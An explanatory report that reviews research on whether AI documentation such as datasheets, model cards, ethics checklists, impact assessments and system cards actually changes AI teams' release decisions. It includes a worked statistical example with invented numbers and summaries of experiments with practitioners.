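# Do transparency checklists and documentation change what AI teams release?

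## The documents and the release decisions they are meant to influence

AI documentation is a team's written record of what a dataset, model or finished product is for, how the team built and tested it, and whom it might harm. Five kinds of document matter here. A datasheet records a team's answers to questions about a dataset. A model card is a short, structured summary of a trained model's purpose, its test results for different groups of people, and the uses to avoid. An ethics checklist is a list of actions or questions for a team to work through during development. An impact assessment is a written analysis of whom a system may affect, how it may harm them, and what the team will do about it, completed before the system is used or launched. A system card covers a whole AI product or a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day), including safety tests and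 safeguards.

Companies, researchers and lawmakers ask for these documents largely in the hope of safer or fairer products. For that to happen, the documents have to affect a release decision. In that decision, a team may launch an AI system or feature as planned, change it first (for example, by retraining a model that makes more mistakes about older people), delay it until testers finish their work, restrict it to certain customers or uses, or cancel it.

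Amazon cancelled an automated hiring system because it amplified the technology industry's gender biases. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020) uses the case to show what biased data can do, but does not suggest that a document prompted the cancellation. People can find problems without filling in forms, so a cancelled product is weak evidence that documentation works. To judge its effect, we need to compare what a team released with what it would have released if nobody had required the document.

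### From idea to launch

Microsoft's public impact assessment template (2022) divides the life of an AI system into planning and analysis, design, development, testing, deployment, maintenance and retirement. In ordinary terms, someone proposes a use for AI, and a team collects data or finds an existing dataset. The team trains a model on the data, or adapts someone else's, and tests it. Engineers connect the model to filters, other software and a user interface. Managers, lawyers or other reviewers then decide whether the product can be released. Some companies set approval gates along the way, which a system cannot pass until a named person or body agrees.

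The product team writes the impact assessment for reviewers it names on the form, and Microsoft wants the required approvals before development begins. Under Microsoft's internal Responsible AI Standard, teams must also update the assessment at least once a year, whenever they add an intended use, and before each new release stage. In one typical field, the team predicts how the system will fail, including false alarms and misses, and describes how those failures would affect the people concerned.

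An ethics checklist can start just as early. DrivenData's *An ethics checklist for data scientists* is the guide to a small program called Deon, which writes a checklist file into a project's folder, ideally as the first step of the project. Data scientists then work through 21 questions that run from informed consent to monitoring after launch. One is whether they can switch off the model, or go back to an earlier version, once it is in use. The readers are mostly the people who fill it in. DrivenData wants the items to start discussions among people acting in good faith, and it invites teams to delete items or mark them as not applicable. (Microsoft researchers have written a checklist limited to fairness.)

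A team is meant to write a datasheet when it gathers its data, a model card when it passes a tested model to other people, and a system card at launch.

### The datasheet and model card proposals

Gebru and colleagues first circulated their proposal for dataset datasheets in March 2018. They took the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Machine learning had no such custom, so a developer could train a model on somebody else's dataset without knowing whom the data described, how its creators had gathered it or what they had left out.

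Gebru and colleagues' questions follow the life of a dataset: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. A typical one is "Are there tasks for which the dataset should not be used?" The dataset's creators write the answers, and the group wanted them to read every question before collecting any data because a question about consent, for example, is far more useful while there is still time to ask for consent.

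Gebru and colleagues expected that writing a datasheet would make a dataset's creators reflect on what they were doing and perhaps change it, and that reading one would help users choose a suitable dataset and avoid misusing it. They also expected datasheets to reduce bias in the resulting models, increase accountability and make results easier to reproduce. Because so much of this depends on the writer stopping to think, Gebru and colleagues opposed automating the process, worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers, and did not intend them as a checklist.

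"Datasheets for Datasets" describes trials of its questions with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when these were grouped in one section, so the paper moved them into the relevant stages of the dataset's life. It also concedes that a datasheet doesn't prove what a dataset contains and that it takes time to write. Because a datasheet's contents may also expose a company to legal risk, as the paper acknowledges, a careful employee has a reason to write vaguely.

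The model card came from an overlapping group, mostly at Google, that included Gebru. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed a record of one or two pages, with nine sections, written by the model's developers. One field is for out-of-scope uses, with the sample entry "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (tokens are words or pieces of words). The intended readers included engineers choosing between models, organisations deciding whether to adopt one, policymakers, and people affected by a model who may want a remedy.

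Mitchell and colleagues' main technical demand was for disaggregated results, meaning test scores for each group of people and for combinations such as older men, because a good average can hide poor results for a small group. They used the example of a model that detects smiles in photographs. Its false discovery rate, the share of its "smiling" verdicts that are wrong, was much higher for older men than for other groups. They suggested two responses, which correspond to different release decisions. The model could be changed by training it further on pictures of older men, or restricted to tasks where spotting a smile matters more than spotting its absence, such as picking out cheerful snapshots.

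Mitchell and colleagues' other example was a model that scores online comments for toxicity. Some users found that version 1 performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". By version 5, its developers had applied methods to reduce the bias, and its performance was much more even. Mitchell and colleagues argued that teams might catch such faults sooner if model cards were a standard part of each launch. They may be right, but the developers reduced this bias without a model card, so the example does not test the claim.

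A model card may also come too late to affect the release decision. Mitchell and colleagues intended it to accompany a model after a careful review had found that the foreseeable benefits outweigh the foreseeable risks. Read literally, this means the developer has already decided to release the model by the time the card appears. The finished card can still influence the developer's next version and other people's decisions, such as a product team's choice of which model to build on. The tests reported in the card can affect the original release, since somebody has to run them earlier, when a bad result could still delay the launch. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on the honesty of the people who write it. They doubted that any standard format could soon prevent misleading cards, and they recommended using outside audits and adversarial testing as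 well.

Datasheets and model cards each describe only part of a product. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, point out that a model can behave differently once engineers combine it with safety filters, other companies' software and an interface. That is the argument for documenting the whole system, including its purpose, its inputs and outputs, and how its components interact. AI companies write system cards for outside researchers, policymakers, customers and the public, and usually publish them at release. A typical field gives the results of a safety test and the safeguard the company added in response. Length is a problem for such a wide audience. Winecoff and Bogen note that the technical reports on Llama 2 and GPT-4, large language models from Meta and OpenAI, can run past 50 dense pages, which suits AI researchers better than other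 readers.

### Four routes from paperwork to better products

Winecoff and Bogen work at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties organisation. They studied how documentation is supposed to improve governance (the way an organisation manages the risks of its AI) and whether it does. They reviewed 37 proposed documentation frameworks, eight of which came with some empirical evidence, and 14 further papers, for a total of 22 empirical studies (21 in the version their organisation published as a report). From these they identified four ways a document could help.

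A team that reuses a dataset or model can learn from its documentation what its makers intended, whether it suits the new purpose, and whether law or company policy forbids the use. Without that record, a team might train a model on personal data and discover only afterwards that it cannot use the result. Documentation's effect on a release therefore depends on somebody reading it and on its being accurate.

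No single group oversees a product from start to finish. A document can help designers, engineers and lawyers talk to each other by giving them a common starting point. Some evidence suggests that practitioners use documents this way, with many skimming what exists and then asking for a meeting. The conversation may be what changes the product, so the document's own effect is hard to measure.

Documentation may prompt ethical reflection. Writers may notice a possible harm because a question made them think about it, and readers because the document mentions it. In the report version, Winecoff and Bogen describe the evidence for this effect on readers as inconsistent. Noticing a harm also may not lead to action, since the people who record a concern may have little say over deadlines or goals.

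The broadest claim for documentation is that it improves development practice generally. Engineers who must justify a choice in writing may choose more carefully. Records also help colleagues reproduce results, avoid old mistakes and prepare for audits. A team that finds a fault before launch can fix it properly, when it might otherwise have to patch a running service or return to an older version. This claim is also the hardest to test, because companies that document well probably do other things well too.

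All four are what Winecoff and Bogen call theories of change. They found limited evidence directly linking documentation to better outcomes. Most of the frameworks had passed only a feasibility test, in which someone, often the framework's inventors, filled in the document for a real or imaginary dataset or model. Such a test shows that a motivated person can complete the form, but it is poor evidence of what a tired engineer would do with a launch days away.

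The finding is that evidence is missing, which does not show that documentation has no effect. Winecoff and Bogen chose papers for their relevance instead of searching exhaustively, left out fairness checklists, and did not observe any company putting a framework into practice. Most of the studies they found looked at a single point in time. They write that company leaders draw on documentation when deciding whether to launch a product, but they offer this as a description of how organisations work and do not measure it. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 industry studies, reports that use of such documents has since grown, but wider use is not evidence that they affect what companies release.

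### Box-ticking and decoupling

Box-ticking means completing a document to satisfy a requirement when its content doesn't affect any decision. Winecoff and Bogen report some conditions that favour it. Practitioners often believe that documentation counts less toward promotion than product work, and under pressure some leave questions blank or reuse text that describes a different system. Box-ticking is a different fault from bad writing, since a meticulous impact assessment may change nothing and a sloppy one may still stop a launch.

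For the same reason, checking that a form is complete does little to determine what a team releases. Microsoft's template requires at least that the manager in charge verify that the assessment is complete, in addition to any approvals the organisation requires. Those approvals, rather than the completeness check, could change a decision if reviewers can really withhold them. DrivenData offers teams a badge to display on projects that use its checklist, without checking their answers.

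The larger pattern is called decoupling, a lasting gap between an organisation's formal policies and its daily work. The idea comes from *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977). Sociologists had generally assumed that organisations adopt formal structures, such as departments, programmes and written procedures, to coordinate complicated work efficiently. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations also adopt them because laws, professions and public opinion treat them as proper. An organisation that conforms gains legitimacy and resources, whether or not the procedures work.

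When procedures get in the way of the work, an organisation would lose efficiency by enforcing them strictly and standing by openly dropping them. Meyer and Rowan argued that many organisations avoid this choice by keeping the formal structure but not following it in daily work. In their examples, hospitals treat patients but try to ignore information on cure rates, and schools play down measures of achievement. Everyone relies on what they called a "logic of confidence", assuming that colleagues are doing their jobs properly and overlooking signs to the contrary. Inspections also become ceremonial, because a real one might uncover something embarrassing.

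Meyer and Rowan expected less decoupling (a gap between official procedure and actual work) where outsiders can judge the output. Customers and governments can inspect each car a manufacturer sells in a way that nobody can inspect a high-school graduate. By this reasoning, AI products are at some risk, because an outsider can confirm that a model card exists far more easily than that the product treats people fairly. The theory is limited as evidence because Meyer and Rowan illustrated their propositions but did not measure how common decoupling was. They also did not think it was dishonest. Committed staff often find informal ways to make things work, so a team with a useless checklist may still build its product carefully.

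*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers, applies the idea to AI ethics. It distinguishes "ethics washing" from genuine action by whether principles and policies become regular practice. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), on responsible AI (RAI), reports the same gap, which its researchers found by accident. They had gone into a technology organisation to improve its governance with templates, checklists and audits. After sitting in on governance and project meetings in 2023, they concluded that the tools needed refining less urgently than they had assumed, and that the bigger problem was that practitioners felt little connection to the process and resisted it.

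In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) argue that people often hold real ethical commitments, but their institutions and professional roles determine which concerns get into the design and which are narrowed or postponed. They reject practitioners' indifference or ignorance as a general explanation. If they are right, adding another question to the form will not help much when the writer already knows the answer but lacks the power to act on it. Winecoff and Bogen describe an ethnographic study of data work that fits this account. The practitioners who labelled the data recognised that identity is complicated, but the organisation still chose to define race as discrete, mutually exclusive categories.

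## How to tell whether a document changed a release

Suppose a company starts requiring model cards and delays three launches over the next year. To find out whether the model cards caused the delays, a researcher has to answer five questions, each of which needs a different kind of evidence.

| Question | Evidence that can answer it |
|---|---|
| Did the team write the document? | Audits of documents |
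| Is it accurate? | Audits that compare the document with the system or dataset |
| Did a decision-maker read it? | Observation and review records, or less reliably interviews |
| Did a decision change? | Launch records, with interviews to explain them |
| Would the decision have changed anyway? | Experiments in working companies, or close substitutes |

The order of the questions matters because a "no" usually ends the inquiry. The main exception is when a team notices a fault while filling in the form and fixes it before anyone else reads the form.

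### Existence and accuracy

A document audit is the easiest of these studies to run. Researchers download a large number of model cards, list the sections a good card should have, and count how many each card fills in. The audit doesn't rely on anyone's memory, and other researchers can repeat the count. It measures completeness, the share of expected sections that a card fills in.

Counting public documents can make a team look worse or better than it is. Winecoff and Bogen point out that a company's internal records may contain details that its published documents leave out. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* describes a team that filled in its responsible-AI templates after the fact, solely to show clients that it had complied. An auditor who saw only the finished templates would mark them complete, although they came too late to affect the work. Version histories help because they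 show whether the team wrote the document before or after it decided on the launch.

Accuracy takes more work to check. To verify a card's error rate of 3% for women over 60, somebody has to obtain the model and run it on suitable data. Checking a datasheet's statement that everyone in a set of photographs consented requires looking at the consent forms. Outsiders often lack access to the model or the forms. Even a correct figure can mislead if the team tested the model only on easy cases.

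### Readers

People's accounts of their own work are often wrong, even when they are honest, so asking people whether they read a document is an unreliable way to find out. *Talk Is Cheap*, an article on research methods, calls inferring what people do from what they say the "attitudinal fallacy".

Hospitals in Colorado reported that using a surgical safety checklist was standard practice, but a statewide survey suggested that use was inconsistent. So for *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (2015), Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues had trained observers at ten hospitals record whether surgical teams completed each part of the checklist. Based on 854 observations, they judged compliance suboptimal. A company's assurance that its reviewers read every impact assessment should be checked in a similar way.

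Watching people work can reveal what an interview would miss. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* draws on about 22 hours of observed meetings and working sessions. It describes a data scientist who skipped a template's sections on fairness and validation and filled in only the part on data sources, which she needed for her immediate task. If an interviewer had asked whether she used the template, she could truthfully have said yes.

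Observation also has limits. These researchers studied one organisation, which did not let them record. They acknowledge that they may have missed informal conversations outside the meetings they attended. People may also behave better when somebody is watching.

Company records can show who opened a document, when they opened it, and who signed the approval. But a signature doesn't prove that anyone read the document, and a manager who never opened an assessment may still have heard its main point in a meeting.

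### Changed decisions

To see whether a decision changed, a researcher needs to know what the team planned before the review and what it released afterwards. Useful records include dated launch plans, review minutes and lists of reviewers' conditions. The researcher should also decide in advance what counts as a material change. Otherwise, a simple count could give rewording a help page the same weight as keeping a product out of schools.

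Launch records are also incomplete. A team that expects awkward questions may drop a risky feature before it files any plan, and the records will then show an uneventful launch, just as they would if the form had no effect. A high rate of late changes may mean that reviewers are catching more faults or that teams have started leaving faults for reviewers to catch.

Interviews can explain why a team changed a release, but interviewees can easily credit the document for a change that a test result prompted. Suppose a team tests a speech recogniser and finds that it mishears people from Glasgow twice as often as people from London. The team records this in the model card and delays the launch, and a manager later recalls that the model card caused the delay.

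The test found the fault, and the team might well have delayed the release even without a card. The card changed the release if the team ran the test only because the card had a space for the result, or if the manager would otherwise never have heard about the fault. An interviewer can ask about both possibilities, but the manager will be guessing what would have happened without the card.

### What would have happened anyway

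The most direct way to estimate what a team would have released without a document is to compare similar teams with and without it. If researchers randomly choose which teams get the document, the groups should otherwise differ only by chance. The experiments on documentation and risk assessment described below measured something other than a company's release decision.

*Privy* (2025) randomly assigned 24 practitioners to one of two versions of a privacy-assessment tool and one of two hypothetical products, such as an AI meeting assistant. Each participant identified three privacy risks and proposed ways to reduce them, and 13 privacy experts then evaluated their reports. This design can show which version of the tool leads to better reports, but not what a company would do with them.

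Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *RiskRAG*, came closer by asking 115 developers, designers and media professionals to choose one of two AI models for a media task. Participants worked with ordinary model cards and with risk reports that software had drafted from existing cards and records of real incidents. The risk reports led to more cautious choices and better arguments for them. But no participant had a sales target or a boss who preferred the other model, and they were choosing between finished models rather than deciding whether to release one.

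Good documentation might even make a risky launch more likely. In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026), teams assessed either a companion chatbot or a medical AI, some with help from an AI tool. Among teams assessing the chatbot, those with the tool reported significantly less anxiety than those without it, and some participants became more willing to recommend the AI to others. One explained that the process showed engineers were trying hard to reduce the risks. If managers react the same way, a thorough assessment could reassure them about a product even if nobody has improved it.

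Other researchers have measured different outcomes. Karen Boyd compared how readily engineers noticed ethical problems with and without a datasheet. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) reports what happened to downloads of 42 models after researchers added fuller cards. In *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025), researchers piloted a new card format with 23 practitioners, but they caution that their results do not definitively prove that it improves decisions in live industrial settings.

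In *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024) distinguish efficacy, which is whether a tool can work in ideal conditions, from effectiveness, which is whether it makes a difference when people use it in their jobs. They read 37 publications on 27 tools, including documentation templates, workshop guides and software. Most of the evaluations tested whether people could use the tool easily, but a form may be easy to complete because it requires so little. Only four publications directly discussed effectiveness.

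Berman and colleagues also found that researchers tended to test one person at a time. In one evaluation, participants had to imagine being their team's decision-maker, so they did not need to persuade one.

Many tools have not had even this much testing. Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025) reviewed 226 responsible-AI tools in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*. Only 36.3% came with any evidence that their creators had checked whether the tools were usable or effective, and even a hypothetical case study counted as such evidence.

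Another problem is that people who already care about responsible AI are more likely to volunteer for a study of it. In four of the publications that Berman and colleagues read, all the participants came from the evaluators' own technology firm. A form that works on enthusiastic volunteers may have no effect on someone like the data scientist in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, who immediately said the project had no concerns when researchers asked about them.

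Those researchers therefore ran an experiment with 29 practitioners, most of whom had no special commitment to the subject. Some read surprising, specific stories about harm from systems like their own, and others read ordinary stories. The first group spent about ten times as long looking for harms as the second, but the researchers did not follow any participants through to a release.

### What 161 studies of practitioners found

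Most research on responsible AI inside companies relies on asking people about their work. In a review published in August 2026, Deng and colleagues searched for papers from 2018 to August 2025 and collected 161 peer-reviewed studies of people who work on AI in industry. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the papers, with an average of 27 participants. Surveys were used in 28 papers and workshops in 26, and some papers combined methods. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch and question people as they work, and two ran controlled experiments.

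The review therefore contains plenty of material on whether companies produce documents and how employees feel about them, but much less on whether those documents change decisions.

Documentation has become more routine. Studies up to 2022 often found that teams kept no records of responsible-AI work, or only patchy ones that depended on motivated individuals. More recent studies describe standard procedures and designated staff. Teams now record how they evaluated a model for possible harms, and some keep databases of failures that users have reported. At some companies, good documentation has become part of employees' performance targets, which gives them a reason to document their work.

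Many companies now have formal procedures for fairness testing, and some leading firms require AI tools to meet risk thresholds before deployment. Awareness of AI ethics also seems to have grown. Emmanuelle Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they described a broad shift toward treating it as important.

Priorities have changed much less. More than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies often give responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners describe shortages of staff, time and money, and in several studies leaders resisted work that would cost money or delay a launch. More than 120 papers also report that practitioners often lack the expertise or training for responsible-AI work, even when it is part of their job. More than 100 report that the available policies and tools are too general for the system at hand.

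Teams also neglect documentation. Standards differ between teams, nobody is sure who is responsible for it, and models change faster than people can update the records. Documentation can evidently become routine without changing priorities. Deng and colleagues warn that new roles, committees and documents may amount to "symbolic compliance" if they don't shape product decisions.

These counts are shares of papers, not of companies, and researchers who study practitioners' challenges will naturally hear about challenges. Some of the apparent progress may come from changes in whom researchers can interview, since companies with responsible-AI teams have more people to talk to. Only nine papers included participants from Asia. Most of the studies concern older predictive systems rather than generative AI, and the review lists OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind among the organizations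 that future studies should examine.

Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and researchers in this field often study Microsoft. All nine have also published papers that met the criteria for inclusion, and they decided what to search for and how to group the results partly from their own research. This doesn't make the findings wrong, and the conclusion that companies neglect this work is unflattering to employers. The authors acknowledge that the review inherits the limits of the studies it covers, including who funded and wrote them.

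### A worked example with invented numbers

A better study would follow real launches at a company. The invented example below shows why even that study could easily be inconclusive.

A firm could give a new impact assessment form to half its teams. Researchers who don't know which teams have the form would examine 100 launches from each half in the year before the form is introduced and 100 from each half in the year after. They would count the launches that teams materially changed before release.

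| | Year before | Year after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams with the new form | 12% | 21% | 9 points |
| Teams without it | 11% | 16% | 5 points |

Somebody who looked only at the teams with the form would credit it with all 9 points. But changes also became more common among teams that never had it, perhaps because the firm had bought better testing software. A method called difference-in-differences uses the second group to estimate what would have happened without the form, and subtracts it:

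(21 − 12) − (16 − 11) = 4 points

If that estimate is right, the form led to a change in about 4 of every 100 launches.

The subtraction isolates the form's effect only if both halves would have followed the same trend without it. Assigning the form at random makes that plausible. If managers gave it to their most enthusiastic teams, those teams might have made more changes anyway. Teams may also share the form with colleagues in the other half, which would shrink the measured effect. And if the form makes teams write down changes that other teams make without recording, the researchers will mistake better record-keeping for more changes.

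Chance is the bigger problem here. With 100 launches in a cell (one group in one year), 12% is only 12 launches, and another year with the same habits might easily have produced 9 or 15. The standard error measures how far an estimate typically strays from the truth through luck of this kind. For a proportion p among n launches, the variance (the square of the standard error) is p(1 − p)/n. If the launches are independent, the variances of the four cells add up, even though the method subtracts some of the percentages, because each cell contributes its own luck:

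√[(0.12 × 0.88 + 0.21 × 0.79 + 0.11 × 0.89 + 0.16 × 0.84) / 100] ≈ 0.071

The standard error is therefore about 7 points, on an estimate of 4. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about −10 to +18 points. The data are consistent with the form changing almost one launch in five, having no effect, or making changes less common. The firm can't distinguish its result from zero, but that doesn't show that the form doesn't work.

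The firm would need roughly 10,000 launches to detect a 4-point effect. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power, meaning that a study would detect a real effect of the stated size four times out of five. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the effect must be about 2.8 times the standard error (1.96 for the threshold plus 0.84 for the power). For a 4-point effect, the standard error can therefore be at most 4/2.8, or about 1.43 points. The four terms in the formula above sum to 0.504, so each of the four cells needs 0.504/0.0143², or roughly 2,500 launches.

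Even this estimate is too low, because launches cluster by team. Ten launches under one cautious manager provide less information than ten under different managers. A standard correction multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of launches per team each year and ρ is the correlation among those launches after accounting for lasting differences between teams. With ten launches per team each year and a ρ of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.45, which raises the requirement to about 3,600 launches per cell.

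Few companies make that many comparable AI launches in two years. With 100 launches per cell, the firm has only about a 9% chance of detecting a real 4-point effect. It would have the usual 80% chance only if the effect were about 20 points. Any significant positive result would also greatly overstate a 4-point effect, because an estimate would have to be about 14 points or more, over three times the true size, to count as significant.

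Assigning the form at random makes the test easier, because the firm can ignore the year before and compare the two halves afterwards. Detecting a 4-point difference then takes about 1,500 launches in each half, although clustering by team reduces precision more than in a before-and-after comparison, because lasting differences between teams no longer cancel out. Several companies could also test the same form and pool their results, provided they agreed on what counts as a material change. Pooled results would depend less on one company's circumstances, since a form may work at one firm because its reviewers can block a launch and fail at another where they can't.

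A smaller firm can still learn from individual cases. If dated records show that reviewers first found out about a fault from the form and postponed the launch the next day because of it, that is good evidence that the form affected that release, but it doesn't show how often forms do so.

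## What developers notice and do when they write or read documentation

Gebru and colleagues expected datasheets to help people avoid misusing data. Boyd (2020) tested part of that idea in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* by watching 23 people who work with machine learning, about a third of them students, examine unfamiliar photographs. Boyd randomly assigned 11 of them to receive a datasheet with the photographs and 12 to work without one.

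### An experiment with a flawed set of photographs

In the task, an imaginary chain of jewellery shops wanted software to find faces in its shops, recognise repeat offenders and detect suspicious behaviour. Boyd deliberately chose 171 photographs that were a bad fit for this. About 71% appeared to show men and 89% white people, so a model trained on them would probably make more mistakes about women and people who aren't white. Other problems to find were that the people in the photographs had not necessarily agreed to this use, that the system would collect data on shoppers, and that it might lead the shops to punish people for crimes they hadn't committed.

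Boyd also wrote the datasheet, which disclosed that the source of the photographs was heavily male and white and that the people in them might not have consented. It didn't mention the problems with the shops' plan.

Participants thought aloud for about 25 minutes while they considered whether and how to use the photographs and what they would do next. Boyd listened for whether they recognised an ethical problem, how they came to understand it, and what they judged should be done about it. In an interview afterwards, participants answered neutral questions about their plan, then questions about the limits of the data, and finally a direct question about ethical or legal issues.

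| When participants first mentioned an ethical problem | With a datasheet | Without a datasheet |
|---|---|---|
| While working | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
| In answer to the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 12 |

Seven of 11 participants with a datasheet raised a problem unprompted, compared with four of 12 without one. With so few people, the difference could be due to chance. If the datasheet had no effect, random assignment would produce a gap at least this large in favour of the datasheet group about 15% of the time.

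Boyd reports that the datasheet group noticed problems earlier and more often. More of them spoke up before the interview, but Boyd didn't trust the exact timings enough to compare them, because participants often recognized problems gradually. For example, a participant might call face recognition "scary" before saying clearly what was wrong with it.

Better evidence that the datasheet mattered is that four of the seven first mentioned a problem while reading it. Even a dry technical description could prompt concern. One participant read about random sampling and began to worry about how image software handles different skin tones. Another dismissed much of the datasheet as irrelevant to the job, but started to feel uncomfortable after reading that nobody had analysed how using the data might affect the people in it.

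A datasheet can also reassure people. One participant took its existence as a sign that somebody had probably already raised some of the concerns, but still went on to question the datasheet closely.

The study's conditions favoured the datasheet. Participants had little else to read, they knew a researcher was recording them, and the datasheet openly described two serious faults. Ten of the 11 opened it, which surprised Boyd, although three complained about its length and set it aside for a while. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, so people in both groups may have been quicker than usual to think about race and policing.

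### From noticing a problem to making a plan

The gap closed when Boyd asked participants directly. By the end of the interview, all 12 participants without a datasheet and ten of the 11 with one had named at least one ethical problem. The remaining participant hadn't read the datasheet. Nearly everyone could evidently spot a problem, but people without a datasheet were less likely to mention it unprompted. Boyd suggests they may have thought it irrelevant to the task.

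A datasheet may help by making ethics seem part of the job, and a colleague might achieve the same by asking one question about it. Boyd thinks just asking could do a lot of good, but suggests doing it at irregular intervals, because people may soon answer "no" out of habit if the question comes up at every meeting.

The interview also made it hard to compare what the two groups would have done. Boyd had asked everyone to finish with a plan, but few people decided what to do about an ethical problem while they were working. Another seven (five with a datasheet and two without) decided only in the interview. Most of the proposals concerned bias, which Boyd's questions had steered people toward, so the interview answers are poor evidence of what a datasheet would lead people to do by itself.

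All four participants who considered looking for a different dataset had the datasheet. Boyd speculates that knowing more about the photographs' origins gave these participants the confidence to reject them. The pattern is suggestive, but it concerns only one of many possible remedies, and the patterns for some others point the opposite way. Four of the six participants who wanted to keep a person involved in the system's decisions had no datasheet, and the participant who considered stopping the project altogether didn't have one either.

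Even after people noticed a problem, it wasn't clear how to fix it, partly because they disagreed about who the photographs should represent. Some wanted the photographs to match the shops' customers, some wanted them to match the US population, and others wanted equal numbers from each group. Two considered digitally darkening pictures of light-skinned people, but one dropped the idea after realizing that facial features differ too.

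Participants with the same datasheet also disagreed about which errors were worse. One feared that police called to a shop might mistake an innocent customer's wallet for a gun, while another preferred extra false alarms to missing a thief.

Many participants expressed concern about privacy and consent, but only two considered doing anything about it. Boyd published the experiment in 2021 as *Datasheets for Datasets help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data*. The evidence supports that title, but it doesn't show that datasheets lead engineers to act on the issues they notice. Boyd's next project was a searchable guide to help engineers who have noticed a problem choose a technical fix.

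### What writers leave out

Boyd's participants had a candid datasheet because a researcher interested in ethics had written it. In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (2022), Heger, Marquis and colleagues studied what practitioners write when they document data themselves. They asked 14 people at one large technology company to describe a dataset they had recently worked with, using a 15-page form with all 51 datasheet questions, and interviewed them before and after. Two of the researchers, Hanna Wallach and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, had helped write the original datasheet proposal.

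Only one of the 11 completed forms that the researchers analysed had consistently detailed answers. Most people answered the first part of a question and ignored the request to explain. For example, one participant wrote "Yes" when asked whether older versions of the data would remain available, and how.

When people didn't know an answer, they often left the space blank or wrote that they were unsure. Only one person asked a colleague to confirm an answer. The questions people struggled with depended on their jobs. People who trained models on finished data often couldn't say how somebody else had collected it, while engineers who managed the raw data struggled with questions about cleaning and labelling.

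Some misunderstandings came from a mismatch between the form and the data. Gebru and colleagues had designed datasheets for fixed datasets, but 10 of the 14 participants chose data that arrived continuously. One wondered how to state the collection period when the company had been collecting data since its founding. Others had combined several sources and weren't sure which one to describe.

Participants didn't connect the questions with responsible AI until the interviewers prompted them, in some cases more than once. Even a participant trained as a team's responsible AI contact mentioned it only after listing other benefits and being prompted.

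Developers most resisted the questions most relevant to harm. Five gave some form of "no" when asked whether there were tasks for which nobody should use their data. Others listed only restrictions that policy or regulation already imposed. One said they "cannot predict the future" when asked what a future user might need to know to avoid treating people unfairly. Another argued that anyone could abuse any data, so they objected to speculating about effects on people at all and wanted to record approved uses instead.

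Heger and colleagues describe this as focusing on whether a team *could* use a dataset, at the expense of whether it *should*. Someone deciding on a release would learn from such a form that company policy permits using the dataset, but not whether the product is likely to hurt anyone.

Heger and colleagues gave participants all the questions at once, after the data existed, which is not how Gebru and colleagues meant teams to use datasheets. Heger and colleagues acknowledge that the study is therefore not a fair trial of datasheets. Some participants still found the exercise thought-provoking, and one began thinking about other datasets while filling in the form.

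One team had already started keeping its own short datasheets after a project failed. Somebody had developed a model with data whose origin nobody had recorded, and a team member said the lack of documentation had made useful data useless.

Writers may also leave out problems they have thought of. In *Using model cards for ethical reflection* (Nunes, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022), eight developers imagined building a model that scores either loan or university applicants, and filled in a model card while thinking aloud. The developers came from academic laboratories, though most had professional experience. They seemed to be selective about which ethical concerns they wrote down. In a longer account of the study, *Using Model Cards for ethical reflection on machine learning models* (Nunes, Barbosa and colleagues, 2024), the researchers report that most of the ethical remarks they identified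 were spoken rather than written. Some of these came in an interview after the card was finished, so the count exaggerates how much people chose to omit.

The study can't show that the card caused the reflection, because every participant used a documentation tool and had received a summary of ethical principles beforehand. The researchers also had developers use the card during design, whereas its inventors expected developers to complete it for a finished model. Used this way, the card did elicit some concrete restrictions. One developer wrote that a lender shouldn't let the model decide on credit automatically, and should treat its score as one more piece of information for a human analyst.

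A real team could adopt that restriction before launch. But the developers in the study tended to rely on someone outside the design team to protect the people the system affected. Such a warning protects applicants only if the lender reads it and the lender's analysts have the time and authority to overrule the score.

### Start-ups, consultants and their clients

Much of the research on documentation comes from very large companies, where somebody may have the job of promoting it. For *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation*, Chang and Custis (2022) interviewed 24 practitioners, 12 at AI platform companies, eight at big technology corporations and four at consulting firms. Both researchers worked for the Partnership on AI, which promotes a common standard for documentation.

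A start-up founder described documentation as a "luxury" when there was a product to build. A start-up's chief technology officer could not justify hiring a risk manager, because the board would prefer another data scientist or more features. If nobody at a firm is responsible for risk, an engineer who records a worrying answer in the documentation may have nobody to report it to.

Consultants also had to please clients. Some clients asked for thorough documentation, and others told them not to prioritize it. Clients couldn't always supply the facts a document required, and some consultants felt unsure about telling a client what was ethical.

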